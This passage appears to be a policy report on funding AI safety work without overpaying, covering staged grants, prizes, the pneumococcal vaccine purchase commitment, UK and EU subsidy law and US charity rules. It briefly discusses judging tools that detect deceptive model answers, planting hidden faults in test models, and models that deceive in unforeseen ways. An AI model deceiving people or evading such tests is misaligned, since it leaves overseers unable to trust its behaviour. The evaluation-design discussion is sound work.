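A funder can avoid having to seek repayment by withholding money until the recipient shows results. It can release a grant in stages, award a prize for finished work, or promise to buy a product that meets a specification. The later the funder pays, the more of the risk of failure the recipient bears.

In the running example so far, the testing tool works once someone pays for it. Suppose instead that the £2.0m of work has only a 40% chance of producing a tool good enough for regulators and developers to rely on.

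### Releasing a grant in stages

In a staged grant, the funder promises a total, pays part of it at the start and releases the rest when the recipient meets agreed conditions. If the project fails halfway, the funder loses what it has already paid. The recipient risks hiring people for a second stage that is never funded.

Suppose a university department with nothing to sell builds the tool. A prototype costs £0.5m and has an even chance of looking good enough to continue. The other £1.5m of work then has an 80% chance of success, so the overall chance is still 40%. A funder that stops after a poor prototype spends on average

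£0.5m + 0.5 × £1.5m = £1.25m,

instead of £2.0m. Staging saves money on failures only. A company that received its full costs in stages would still keep all the profit from a success.

Part of the largest recent grant in AI safety depends on the recipient's growth, not its findings. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms as $108m unconditionally and $52m conditional on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution is a nonprofit founded in June 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), and works on the theory of alignment and on rigorous experiments. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. It is slightly more than Coefficient Giving gave to all technical AI safety work in 2025.

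Coefficient Giving can keep up to a third of the money if Resolution can't find enough good researchers, but it bears the loss if Resolution hires well and the research leads nowhere. This is reasonable because Resolution aims either to speed up progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard, and paying only for success would discourage the second. However, the hiring condition gives Resolution a reason to lower its standards, since it must grow to receive the full amount. The announcement gives no thresholds for hiring or computing.

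Resolution has no owners who could keep future profits, so the main risk is paying too much for staff and computing. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms. The two sides went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks, which left little time to find out whether a smaller sum would have been enough. Because part of the grant is conditional, the funder can review the budget again once it knows how many people have joined.

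### A prize for the testing tool

With a prize, the funder pays nothing until the work is finished. The company needs £0.66m on average to close its funding gap, and it has a 40% chance of winning, so the prize must be

£0.66m ÷ 0.40 = £1.65m.

The table compares this prize with an upfront grant of £0.66m, assuming that the tool earns money only if it works and that its commercial prospects are otherwise unchanged.

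| Outcome | Probability | Owners' gain with a £0.66m grant | Owners' gain with a £1.65m prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool doesn't work | 60% | −£1.34m | −£2.00m |
| Tool works but earns nothing | 20% | −£1.34m | −£0.35m |
| Tool works and earns £3m | 18% | £1.66m | £2.65m |
| Tool works and earns £40m | 2% | £38.66m | £39.65m |
| Average | | £0 | £0 |

A funder with ten such projects would expect to pay £6.6m either way. But the prize gives the company a reason to finish the project, and a company that privately thinks its design won't work has no reason to enter.

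A prize doesn't remove the company's information advantage. If the company knows its chance of success is really 60%, the prize is worth £0.99m to it on average, and the funder overpays by £0.33m.

The company also has to trust the funder. Once the company has spent £2.0m, the funder could offer it less, knowing the money is gone whether or not the company accepts. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, assume that donors deal with it by locking their money in an account they can't use for anything else. A charity could do the same with prize money.

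Payment in arrears is hard on small teams, and a prize is harder still because the team receives nothing until the project is finished. The funder can pay some of the money upfront, reducing the prize by £2.50 for every £1 it advances.

| Paid in advance | Prize | Money the team must find |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £1.65m | £2.00m |
| £0.30m | £0.90m | £1.70m |
| £0.66m | £0 | £1.34m |

The funder pays £0.66m on average in all three rows, but a team without savings can't finance any of them alone. The team could look for an investor to pay the full £2.0m in return for the prize and the tool's profits. If that investor wanted £2.4m back on average, the prize would have to rise to £2.65m, raising the funder's average cost to £1.06m. It may be cheaper for the funder to advance the missing money itself in return for shares.

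A nonprofit with nothing to sell has a funding gap of the full £2.0m, so it would need a £5.0m prize, as well as £2.0m to cover its costs until the funder awarded it. It therefore needs a grant for those costs, which a prize can only supplement.

### Prizes in AI safety research

The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026), a small fund, uses both grants and prizes to support research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that helps people correct it and shut it down. It planned to award at least $200,000 in 2026, about half as grants and half as prizes for work done that year. It set aside $40,000 for prizes at the end of September and at least $60,000 for mid-December. The manager hopes a grant will get a project started and prizes will support it more fully once it has proved good. Researchers don't need to apply for a prize, and the same work can win more than once.

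The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round of grants shows why a funder might prefer to judge finished work. The fund received over 100 applications requesting about $2.5m in total and made eight grants worth $132,000, from $1,500 for a pilot study to $35,000 for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, the fund's manager rates about three-quarters of the applications as unpromising on a first reading and calls adverse selection a primary enemy, because applicants write to persuade and many lie. With a prize, the manager can read the research itself. But several of the eight recipients, including an undergraduate, are new to the field and might not have started without money in advance.

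Earlier prizes in the field were also small, and mostly bought ideas:

- Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *Announcement*, reported over 40 entries to their AI Alignment Prize in its first two months. They gave six winners a total of $15,000, three times what they had planned.
- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to make an AI model report what it knows. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it assessed 30 proposals and paid eight people $70,000.
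- AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for work on corrigibility and on models that learn the wrong goal, though it expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000.

Prizes can buy more research effort per dollar than grants, as the Corrigibility Research Fund's manager argues, but largely because most entrants work for nothing. AI Alignment Awards paid out less than $1,000 per submission. People with jobs or savings can more easily risk working unpaid, so a field that relied on prizes would lose some of its researchers.

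An unexpected prize can't have caused the work it rewards. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament that it had not specifically funded. The tournament was already over, so the award could add to research only by encouraging other people to expect similar rewards. A fund that awards prizes every year does more to create that expectation than one unexpected prize, which does little.

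### A promise to buy

Under an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to pay for a product that doesn't yet exist or is in short supply. As with a prize, the company bears the risk that the product fails, but it also bears the risk that nobody wants it.

The best-tested example is a vaccine against pneumococcus, the leading cause of severe pneumonia. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy it for poor countries, and Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the scheme in 2009. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the terms, explain them in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

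Each manufacturer signed ten-year contracts to supply a fixed number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to its promised supply, and a promise of 200 million doses a year would earn the whole fund. A company that promised 30 million doses a year got 15%, or $225 million. Gavi paid this as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the contracted doses, so those cost $7.00 each. Over all 300 million doses, the extra payment averages $0.75 a dose.

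The link to promised supply was important because, if Gavi had only added a subsidy to each dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

| Manufacturer | Doses a year | Price after the subsidy | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 72 million | $3.50, later $3.05 | $540m |
| Pfizer | 93 million | $3.50, later $2.90 | $697.5m |
| Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75m |

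Gavi normally guaranteed to buy only 20%, 15% and 10% of the agreed supply in the first three years, so manufacturers bore most of the risk of low demand. In 2013 it guaranteed a much larger quantity, and Pfizer lowered its price in return. These figures come from Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, which covers all contracts up to 2020.

A safety funder could similarly promise to pay the company £16,500 for each of the first 100 organisations that adopt the testing tool. If all 100 adopted it, the company would get £1.65m, the same as the prize, but if only 40 did, it would get £0.66m. The company would need a higher price per user to earn £0.66m on average, unless it was sure that a working tool would attract all 100.

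### Did the vaccine commitment overpay?

By early 2020, manufacturers had developed three pneumococcal vaccines and health workers had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives, according to Kremer and colleagues. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. Their best comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than use of the rotavirus vaccine did.

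The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières thinks the donors paid too much. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the problem was its price, not a lack of research. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, and the people who set the price lacked data on the companies' costs. MSF adds that Gavi's independent assessment put the price well above the estimated manufacturing cost.

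Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest one the company would have accepted, not with manufacturing cost. A company also has to pay for its factory, and it may fear that a low price for poor countries will lead richer ones to demand the same. Donors didn't know the lowest price the company would accept, and a refusal would have led to many deaths. In one calculation, Kremer and colleagues found that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2.00 if the lower offer carried even a 4% risk of refusal, though the result depends on how the donors would have used the savings.

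They have the right standard, but they also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price. One company likely had much higher costs than the other, yet both took the same offer. Both also stayed when their prices later fell, to $3.05 for GSK and $2.90 for Pfizer, but this is weaker evidence because by then they had built their factories and could gain by selling at any price above their running costs. A single price for two companies with different costs will usually overpay one of them. The donors probably overpaid by an unknown amount, though the scheme may still have been a good use of their money.

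The case is less helpful on whether a promise to buy produces new research. Vaccines suited to poor countries were already in late trials by 2007, so the money mainly bought factory capacity. The one newcomer, the Serum Institute, got 5% of the fund. It also received substantial direct funding for its product, and a small safety team would similarly need a grant as well as a prize. Usher (2020) reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that donors moved what was left to a fund for COVID-19 two days after the institute signed.

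### Meeting the measure and missing the aim

A company working for a prize or a purchase promise has a reason to meet the written terms, whatever the funder meant by them. This happened to some extent even with vaccines. MSF reports that Pfizer and GSK expanded their factories only enough to supply the doses they had promised. The forecasts behind those promises were too low, and shortages delayed the vaccine in 23 countries.

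The vaccine scheme set minimum technical standards, and an independent committee checked each product against them before the contract took full effect. AI safety funders have no agreed equivalent. Suppose a funder offers the £1.65m prize for a tool that catches 90% of the deceptive answers in a published set of 1,000. A company could spend £0.3m tuning a program to those 1,000 answers and make a profit of £1.35m, even if the program were useless on a new model. A company that tried to build a good tool would only break even on average.

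The company needn't intend to cheat, because engineers work on whatever decides the payment. Goodhart's law describes this problem, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The Corrigibility Research Fund lists a similar risk for its own grants, which is that AI companies could use new benchmarks to make their models seem corrigible when they aren't. When the fund's manager had an AI model double-check the applications, the model sometimes responded favorably because an applicant's code passed as many tests as the applicant had claimed. "That is entirely not the fraud risk that I'm concerned with," the manager wrote in the fund's account. The claims were true, but they didn't show that the research was worth doing.

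A funder can avoid a fixed measure by letting experts judge the finished work, as the Corrigibility Research Fund does. The company must then guess what the judges will like. If it thinks they would recognise a good tool only three times in four, its chance of winning falls from 40% to 30%, and the prize must rise to £2.20m. But judges can reward findings that a measure would miss. The fund's manager said in a comment on its announcement (Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026) that some of the prize money would go to a critic of corrigibility.

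Another safeguard in purchase promises is to make users pay a little themselves. Kremer and colleagues call this a sort of "kill switch" for products that meet the specification but that nobody finds useful. The testing tool is free, but a regulator would still have to use staff time to install it and run it on a real model. The funder could pay the company only for each organisation that had done this, and would need to check that the company hadn't paid the organisation to do it.

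Some safety work is easier to specify. In software verification, researchers write a mathematical proof that a program does what a formal description requires, and another program checks the proof. A funder can pay for a valid proof without trusting the company that wrote it. Resolution similarly argues that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing", or raising test scores.

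But a proof shows only that a system meets a written description, which may be inaccurate or incomplete. With a $20,000 grant from the corrigibility fund, two researchers are trying to define corrigibility mathematically and check their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean can confirm that an AI system fitting their definition would allow people to shut it down, but not that any real system fits the definition or that the definition covers everything people mean by corrigibility. Proofs suit security software better, because engineers can describe precisely what an intruder must not be able to do. Even there, an attacker may find a route that the description left out, so there is good reason to pay a separate team to attack the result, as ARIA planned to.

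A funder can also specify a working test if it knows the right answers and the company doesn't. It could train 50 models, hide a fault in half of them, and pay only if the company's tool found most of the faults with few false alarms. The company couldn't tune the tool to models it had never seen. This works for faults that the funder knows how to plant, but it gives much less assurance about a model that has learned to deceive people in a way nobody has thought of, which is the case that worries many safety funders most.

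Results that are easy to specify tend to be close to a finished product, and by that stage a company may need little help. The vaccine donors could write precise terms partly because the vaccines were nearly ready. Prizes and purchase promises therefore suit a fairly narrow group of safety projects, those whose results an outsider can check but customers won't pay for. An open proof that a widely used program is secure would qualify, and the testing tool might too, if the funder kept its test models secret.

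## What subsidy law allows governments to pay

A government's grant, loan, share purchase or promise to buy a finished product may count as a subsidy, in which case subsidy law limits how much the government can pay. A charity's grant to a company is not a subsidy in law. The UK government's *Subsidy Control Statutory Guidance* states that the main purpose is to prevent excessive distortion of competition, and adds that avoiding wasteful subsidies frees taxpayers' money for better uses.

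### What counts as a subsidy

Under the *Subsidy Control Act 2022*, help for a business is a subsidy if it meets four conditions:

- A public authority gives it, directly or indirectly, from public resources.
- It gives one or more enterprises an economic advantage, which means better terms than they could reasonably have expected on the market.
- It favours some enterprises over others.
- It affects, or could affect, competition or investment within the UK, or trade or investment between the UK and other countries.

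A £2.0m government grant for the testing tool would probably meet all four conditions. The company could not get free money on the market, it would be the only recipient, and a free tool could take customers from firms that sell AI testing. The last condition is open to some argument, because the effect must be more than incidental or hypothetical, according to the Department for Business and Trade's guide for officials, *Subsidy Control rules*.

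EU law has a similar test for state aid. The EU treaty covers help from state resources that favours certain businesses, distorts or threatens to distort competition, and affects trade between member countries. The British test is wider in one way, since it also covers purely domestic effects, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out in *The Subsidy Control Act*.

The bigger difference between UK and EU law is who decides whether a subsidy is allowed. A British authority can give a subsidy if it concludes that the subsidy meets the requirements of the Subsidy Control Act. The EU generally prohibits aid unless the European Commission has authorised it or a block exemption covers it, according to CMS's *UK subsidy control guide*.

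Private money can also count as public under the British Act if a public authority in substance decides to give it. A grant to a company from OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project could therefore be a subsidy if the AI Security Institute in substance decides which applicants receive that money. The same could be true of grants to companies from money that charities channel through a government programme.

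### When a university or charity counts as a business

An enterprise is anyone who offers goods or services on a market, but only to the extent that they do so. A charity that sells software, for example, is an enterprise only in its software business. The UK AI Security Institute tells applicants that a research body that sells AI models commercially may be an enterprise, while a university doing fundamental research without commercial sales is not.

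A government could therefore pay a university department the full £2.0m for the testing tool if the department sold nothing. If it also ran a paid hosted version, any grant money that supported the paid service could be a subsidy, so the university would need to keep separate accounts. Under the Commission's research rules, a research organisation can normally use up to 20% of its yearly capacity for closely related commercial work without bringing its other public funding under state aid law.

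A company could also argue that its work has a non-economic purpose, which the Act disregards, because the tool is free. But the company expects to earn £1.34m on average from advice and a hosted version, which is good evidence of an economic purpose. The legal distinction roughly matches the funding gap here, because the law allows full funding for recipients with nothing to sell.

A company can also receive a subsidy without receiving cash, for example if a university builds a tool with public money and gives the company exclusive rights to it for less than they are worth. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of answers for applicants to an earlier programme, says that any access partners get to results or intellectual property must comply with subsidy rules. The programme offered up to £200,000 per project and required recipients to publicise their results and release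 software under an open licence, which reduces the benefit a partner can keep to itself.

### The £315,000 limit

British authorities can give an enterprise up to £315,000 without applying most of the Subsidy Control Act's requirements. The limit applies to the total of such awards from all authorities over the current financial year and the two before it. Companies under common control share one limit, so a developer can't get more by applying through several subsidiaries.

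The authority first tells the company how much it proposes to give. The company confirms in writing that the award will not take it over the limit, and the authority then confirms the amount and date. Nobody has to show that the company needs the money, so in the version of the running example with a 4% chance of earning £40m, the government could lawfully pay £315,000 towards a tool that the company would have built anyway.

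The Alignment Project applies this limit to applicants that count as enterprises. The UK AI Security Institute warns that these applicants may be ineligible if they have received more than £315,000 in such grants over the past three fiscal years. The project's average award is about £450,000, which is more than a company relying on this exemption could receive.

The testing tool's £0.66m gap is more than twice the limit. A £315,000 grant would leave the company £345,000 worse off on average, so it would refuse. A company would accept only if it expected to earn at least £1.685m from its £2.0m tool, and such a company needs little help or none. A company that received £315,000 in March 2027 could receive another £315,000 in April 2029, but the two grants together would still fall £30,000 short of the gap.

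A separate exemption allows up to £725,000, which would cover the gap, but only for services of public economic interest. These are essential services, such as post, that the market would not supply properly. Running the tool for regulators might conceivably qualify, but building it looks more like ordinary research. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews how the Act is working, saw no case for broadening the exemption, according to *UK Subsidy Control*, a September 2026 summary by the law firm TLT.

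### The British test of need and proportion

For larger sums, an authority must consider seven principles and must not pay unless it believes the subsidy is consistent with them. Three of the principles concern harm to competition and trade. The other four also bear on overpayment:

- The subsidy should remedy a market failure or address an unfairness, such as regional disadvantage.
- It should be proportionate and limited to what is necessary.
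- It should make the company do something that it would not do otherwise.
- It should not normally cover costs that the company would have paid itself.

A £0.66m grant for the testing tool satisfies all four requirements. A £2.0m grant also changes what the company does, since it would otherwise build nothing, but it is £1.34m more than necessary. If the chance of the £40m outcome is 4%, any grant fails, because the company would build the tool without one.

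Taken literally, these principles prohibit overpayment. But the authority assesses its own subsidy, and the statutory guidance expects it to work with the company to establish its plans and incentives. If the company said the tool was worth only £0.5m to its owners, and officials had good reason to believe this, they could approve a £1.5m grant. The law requires them to consider whether the sum is necessary but gives them no better way to find out than working with the company.

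Officials must also explain why the alternatives to a subsidy would not work. The UK government's *Subsidy control principles assessment guide* lists regulation, direct provision by the authority, and loans or equity on commercial terms. The funding gap rules out the last of these, because no loan or share purchase on commercial terms would make the tool worth building. Officials would still have to explain why the government should not build the tool itself or require developers to pay for it.

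The checks are lightest for the sums that AI safety programmes usually pay. Officials can follow a simpler worked example for subsidies under £1m, according to the UK government's *Subsidy control principles assessment case study* (2026). Review by the CMA's Subsidy Advice Unit is compulsory only above £25m, or £5m in sectors the government considers sensitive. The general threshold was £10m until 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *UK subsidy control regime*. The unit has 30 working days to report on the authority's assessment, but it can't block the subsidy.

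The Subsidy Advice Unit's reports can still expose weak reasoning. In 2026 the unit examined a proposed subsidy to the British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that finances smaller firms. In its *Final report British Business Bank*, the unit asked for more detail on how the bank tests for additionality in its programmes. Few AI safety grants are large enough for this kind of review.

A competitor can challenge a subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, usually within a month of its publication. The tribunal can order the authority to recover the money, but it reviews whether the decision was lawful, not whether the subsidy was good value. It had found the authority's decision rational in every subsidy case it had heard by the time of TLT's summary. The CMA thought it too early to judge enforcement from so few cases. It also found that some authorities had dropped planned subsidies because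 of the Act's requirements, so the law may prevent some overpayment without litigation.

### Approved schemes

An authority that expects to make many similar awards can set up a scheme and assess its rules once, instead of assessing each award. Competitors can't challenge awards that fit the rules. The government has also set up and assessed six schemes, called streamlined routes, that any authority can use. One covers research, development and innovation, and the government planned to publish a revised version in autumn 2026.

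This would save a safety fund with 60 recipients a lot of paperwork. But a scheme that paid half of each project's cost could give the tool company £1.0m, which is £0.34m more than its gap, without anyone calculating the gap. The Department for Business and Trade tells authorities to test a scheme on "edge cases", the permitted awards most likely to break the principles. For a safety fund, that would be a grant at the maximum rate to a company with excellent commercial prospects.

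### EU research aid and the funding gap

EU governments can also give a business up to €300,000 over three years without approval. For most larger research grants, they use the block exemption described earlier, which sets the maximum percentages of cost that grants can cover. The Research Council of Norway makes research grants under Article 25 of the exemption regulation, which Norway follows although it is outside the EU.

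A company normally has to apply before it starts work, which is a basic check on additionality, but officials do not have to calculate a funding gap for these grants. At the highest rate for industrial research, 80%, a small firm could lawfully receive £1.6m for the testing tool, which is £0.94m more than it needs.

The funding gap matters when a government wants to go beyond the block exemption and asks the Commission for approval. The Commission then compares what the company expects to earn from the project with what it would earn from its most likely alternative. If the alternative to the testing tool is to do nothing, the permitted aid is £0.66m. If the same engineers would otherwise build a product with an expected profit of £0.3m, it is

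£0.66m + £0.3m = £0.96m.

The higher figure is fair if the other product is real, because the company would turn down anything less. But the company can then overstate its alternative as well as understate the tool's prospects. The Commission therefore looks for internal documents, such as board papers, that the company wrote while making the choice.

### Investing as a private investor would

Money that a public authority lends or invests on market terms is not a subsidy, however large the sum. British lawyers call this the commercial market operator principle, and EU law has an equivalent.

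In 2024 the Greater Manchester Combined Authority lent about £120m to Renaker, a company building homes in central Manchester. Aubrey Weis, who runs a rival property business, argued that the loans were a subsidy. A tribunal found that they were on commercial terms, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in June 2026. Brick Court Chambers' *Weis v Greater Manchester Combined Authority [2026] EWCA Civ 825* (2026), a note from the chambers of the authority's barrister, reports that the court also approved the tribunal's decision to judge for itself whether the terms were commercial. An authority therefore can't rely on its own opinion that its terms are commercial.

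A government that claims to be investing on market terms needs evidence, as the Scottish Government's *Subsidy control* guidance stresses. The best evidence is usually a private investor who puts in a substantial sum on equal terms, which gives governments a legal reason to invest alongside private investors.

The private investor would refuse to invest in the testing tool on equal terms. If the government went ahead alone and paid £2.0m for a company worth £1.34m on average, £0.66m of the price would be a subsidy, even though the government owned all the shares. In the earlier deal with cheaper shares for the investor, the government would pay £1.5m for shares worth £0.67m, so the subsidy would be £0.83m.

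A government safety funder usually invests because no private investor would, which is also a reason to think that its investment is a subsidy. The private-investor test does not count the public benefit of safer AI, because a profit-seeking investor would not pay for it.

The funder could split its payment, as suggested earlier, into a £0.66m grant and a £0.67m investment on equal terms with a private investor. Officials would assess the grant against the principles and could cite the private investor's participation as evidence that the share price was fair. However, the investor joins only because of the grant, so a tribunal might examine the two payments together.

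The Alignment Project avoids much of the difficulty by leaving investment in companies to its private funders, as the UK AI Security Institute explains to applicants. These investments are outside the Act if the funders choose the companies themselves. But funders who seek a commercial return would turn down the testing tool because it is too unprofitable. The £0.66m for the company is also too much for the small-sums exemption, so the company needs a grant under the full principles or an approved scheme.

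### How the United States differs

American federal law has no general test that agencies must apply before subsidising a business. Congress and the agencies set the terms for each programme, and these vary widely. The CHIPS programme examined companies' forecasts and took a share of unexpected profits, while the small-business research programme does not ask firms for a contribution or shares.

General grant rules limit which costs an agency can pay and usually prevent the recipient from adding a profit margin. When an agency buys research under a contract, procurement law normally requires competition and a fair and reasonable price. If only one company can bid, the agency may demand detailed cost data. These rules help to prevent a company from charging £2.5m for a £2.0m tool, but nobody has to check whether £0.66m would have been enough unless the programme's own rules require it.

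Competitors also have less power to object. A company that loses a federal contract can protest against the award, but companies have no general right to challenge a grant on the grounds that it distorts the market. The United States belongs to the World Trade Organization, whose subsidies agreement lets countries act against the harmful effects of subsidised imports, but that agreement covers goods and so has little bearing on free software.

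### What the law protects and what it leaves open

Subsidy law protects competitors, investment and trade. It does not generally require companies to share later profits with the public. If officials pay the company £0.66m after an honest assessment and the tool then earns £40m, the owners make £38.66m and the subsidy remains lawful. British authorities have a statutory right to recover a subsidy, but only the part that the company spent on something other than the agreed purpose.

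The British rules for services of public economic interest are stricter. They require an authority to limit the subsidy to the cost of the service plus a reasonable profit, check at least every three years that it remains within that limit, and recover any excess. Parliament did not apply a similar rule to research grants, so a safety funder that wants a share of later profits has to put it in the contract. Subsidy law generally allows this, and repayment terms can make a larger grant easier to justify because they reduce its net value to the company.

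Disclosure helps competitors more than taxpayers. British authorities must normally enter a subsidy in a free public database within three months. Awards under a scheme or the small-sums exemption need an entry only if they exceed £100,000, while other subsidies need one whatever their size. An entry can show the recipient, amount and purpose, which is enough for a rival to decide whether to complain. It doesn't show what the company expected to earn, so outsiders can't tell whether the government paid too much. Users have also complained of incomplete and out-of-date entries, according to TLT. EU governments publish most research awards above €100,000.

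The table compares the arrangements under British law.

| | Commercial investment | Ordinary subsidy scheme | Government safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Profit | More research, jobs or investment by businesses | Safety work that the market would not fund |
| Price | What the shares are worth | Usually a percentage of costs, up to a maximum | Ideally the funding gap, £0.66m for the testing tool |
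| Later profit | Investor gets its share | Company usually keeps it | Company keeps it unless the contract says otherwise |
| Legal test | Would a private investor have accepted these terms? | Do the scheme's rules meet the seven principles? | No test of need up to £315,000; above that, the seven principles or an approved scheme |
| Disclosure | No entry in the subsidy database | Scheme, and awards above £100,000 | Any award outside a scheme, but small-sum and scheme awards only above £100,000 |

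## What charity law requires, and the contract terms that secure it

A charity that funds the testing tool with its own money must show that the money serves the public and that any gain to the company's owners is incidental. It doesn't have to assess the effect on competition. The public-benefit condition applies when the charity pays, but the charity needs contract terms to keep the work public afterwards.

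### Why a charity can pay a company

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2012) sets out the American test of whether an organisation serves a public or a private interest. One of its examples of an organisation that fails is a museum that exhibits unknown artists and gives them 90% of the price when a work sells. Another, an organisation that only teaches a course owned by its president's company, fails even if it pays reasonable royalties. A foundation that existed only to fund its founder's testing company would probably fail for the same reason, even if it paid a fair price.

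American tax lawyers usually treat a private benefit as incidental if the charity could not achieve its purpose without providing it and if it is small next to the public benefit. A £2.0m grant for the testing tool leaves the owners £1.34m better off on average. The charity could have avoided providing this benefit, because the company would have accepted £0.66m, though the benefit may look small if the tool is worth £10m to the public. The first condition is the closest that charity law comes to banning overpayment. In practice the charity applies the test itself, and the tax authority checks only if it audits.

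### Supervising a grant

American law is stricter with private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one person, family or company. The IRS, the US tax authority, taxes a foundation's grant to a company unless the foundation takes "expenditure responsibility", meaning it supervises how the company spends the money. The tax starts at 20%, so a £2.0m grant without supervision would cost the foundation at least another £0.4m.

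Council on Foundations' *What is Expenditure Responsibility?* divides the work into five steps:

1. The foundation checks that the project is charitable and that the company can carry it out.
2. The two sides sign an agreement that states the purpose, bans lobbying with the money and requires the company to return anything it doesn't spend on the project.
3. The company keeps the grant in a separate fund.
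4. The company reports regularly on its spending.
5. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS.

Like the Alignment Project's cost rules, these steps track the £2.0m and ignore what the tool later earns.

A foundation can avoid the procedure by buying a service. Payments for services to the foundation itself are not normally grants, according to *Expenditure Responsibility*, a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin. Hiring a company to test a model for the foundation would count as buying such a service. It is harder to argue that a free tool for everyone else is a service to the foundation.

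The extra work puts some funders off. In its *Request for proposals* for AI governance, Open Philanthropy allows grants for specific projects inside companies but expects them to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons". It offers unrestricted support only to non-profits.

### The tests for a programme-related investment

A foundation's ordinary investments must not endanger its charitable work. If one does, the foundation pays a tax of 10% of the sum invested, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*. Paying £2.0m for a company worth £1.34m on average would be hard to defend as an ordinary investment.

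A programme-related investment is exempt from this tax. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments*, it has to meet three conditions:

- Its primary purpose is charitable, which includes scientific and educational purposes.
- Earning income or a gain in value is not a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or elections is not a purpose at all.

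To meet the first condition, the investment must significantly further the foundation's charitable work, and the foundation must be able to say that it would not have invested otherwise. The second requirement concerns the foundation's motives. Neither depends on whether the company would have built the tool anyway, so an investment with no additionality can meet the condition.

The second condition depends partly on whether investors interested only in profit would have accepted the same terms. A large profit doesn't by itself prove that the foundation was seeking one.

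The US Treasury added nine examples in the Federal Register (2016), and one closely resembles the testing tool. In that example, a drug company could develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries, but neither it nor its rivals will, because the return is too low. A foundation buys shares in a subsidiary that will develop the vaccine, and expects less than a market return. The subsidiary must sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford, but can charge other customers the market rate. It must also publish its results promptly once it has had time to secure patents.

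A commenter on the draft asked the Treasury to drop the publication duty from this example. The Treasury kept it because the example came from a real ruling, but said that an investment could still qualify if it lacked some of the example's elements.

Other examples in the Federal Register allow a foundation to buy shares with a potentially high return, or to guarantee a bank loan. The foundation pays nothing at the start for a guarantee, but if it guaranteed a £2.0m loan for the testing tool, it would have to repay the bank in four cases out of five, at an average cost of £1.6m before interest. The owners would keep whatever the tool earned above £2.0m, which averages £0.94m, and all of that is overpayment.

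Programme-related investments have tax advantages too. JD Supra's *IRS Issues New Guidance to Private Foundations on Program Related Investments* explains that they generally count towards the amount a foundation must distribute each year. They also don't count towards the legal limits on how much of a business a foundation can own.

### Could a foundation pay £2.0m for the testing tool?

A foundation could pay £2.0m for the tool company, although it could expect only £1.34m back even if it got every share. No profit-seeking investor would accept those terms, which is good evidence that the foundation's purpose is charitable. But investors would also refuse a much worse deal, so their refusal doesn't show that the foundation is paying a reasonable price.

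| Foundation's share of the company for £2.0m | Expected return | Net cost | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1.34m | £0.66m | £0 |
| 50% | £0.67m | £1.33m | £0.67m |
| 10% | £0.13m | £1.87m | £1.21m |

Accepting worse terms makes it easier for the foundation to show that it wasn't investing for profit. Only the private benefit rule gives it a legal reason to ask for more than 10%.

The foundation's file should contain:

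- **The charitable purpose.** The file should describe the tool as scientific research with public results. "Testing for public safety" is a recognised purpose for an American charity, but it isn't one that a programme-related investment can serve.
- **The forecast.** This should show the three possible outcomes and the £1.34m average. Refusals from commercial investors are useful here, although they reveal little about the size of the funding gap, because the test is whether such investors would accept the terms.
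- **The reason for the price.** The foundation should record what it did to find the least the company would accept. The investment tests don't require this, but it helps to show that any private benefit is incidental.
- **The company's signed commitment.** The IRS's *Terms of program-related investments* requires the company to use the money only for the stated purpose, keep proper records and report at least once a year. The company can't spend the money on lobbying.
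- **An exit condition.** The foundation might plan to sell once 100 organisations use the tool. The Treasury regards an exit tied to the charitable purpose, and agreed at the outset, as potentially important evidence of motive.
- **A list of the other shareholders.** The foundation needs this to check for self-dealing.

If the chance of the £40m outcome were 4%, all the shares would be worth £2.14m on average. A commercial investor might then accept the same terms, and the foundation would find it harder to explain why the company needed a charity's money.

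The foundation also has to monitor the investment, which can lose its protection if it starts to serve an illegal purpose or the private purposes of the foundation's managers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the foundation has 30 days from learning of such a change before the tax on risky investments can apply. A foundation with no contractual right to exit could easily miss that deadline.

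### When donors own shares in the company

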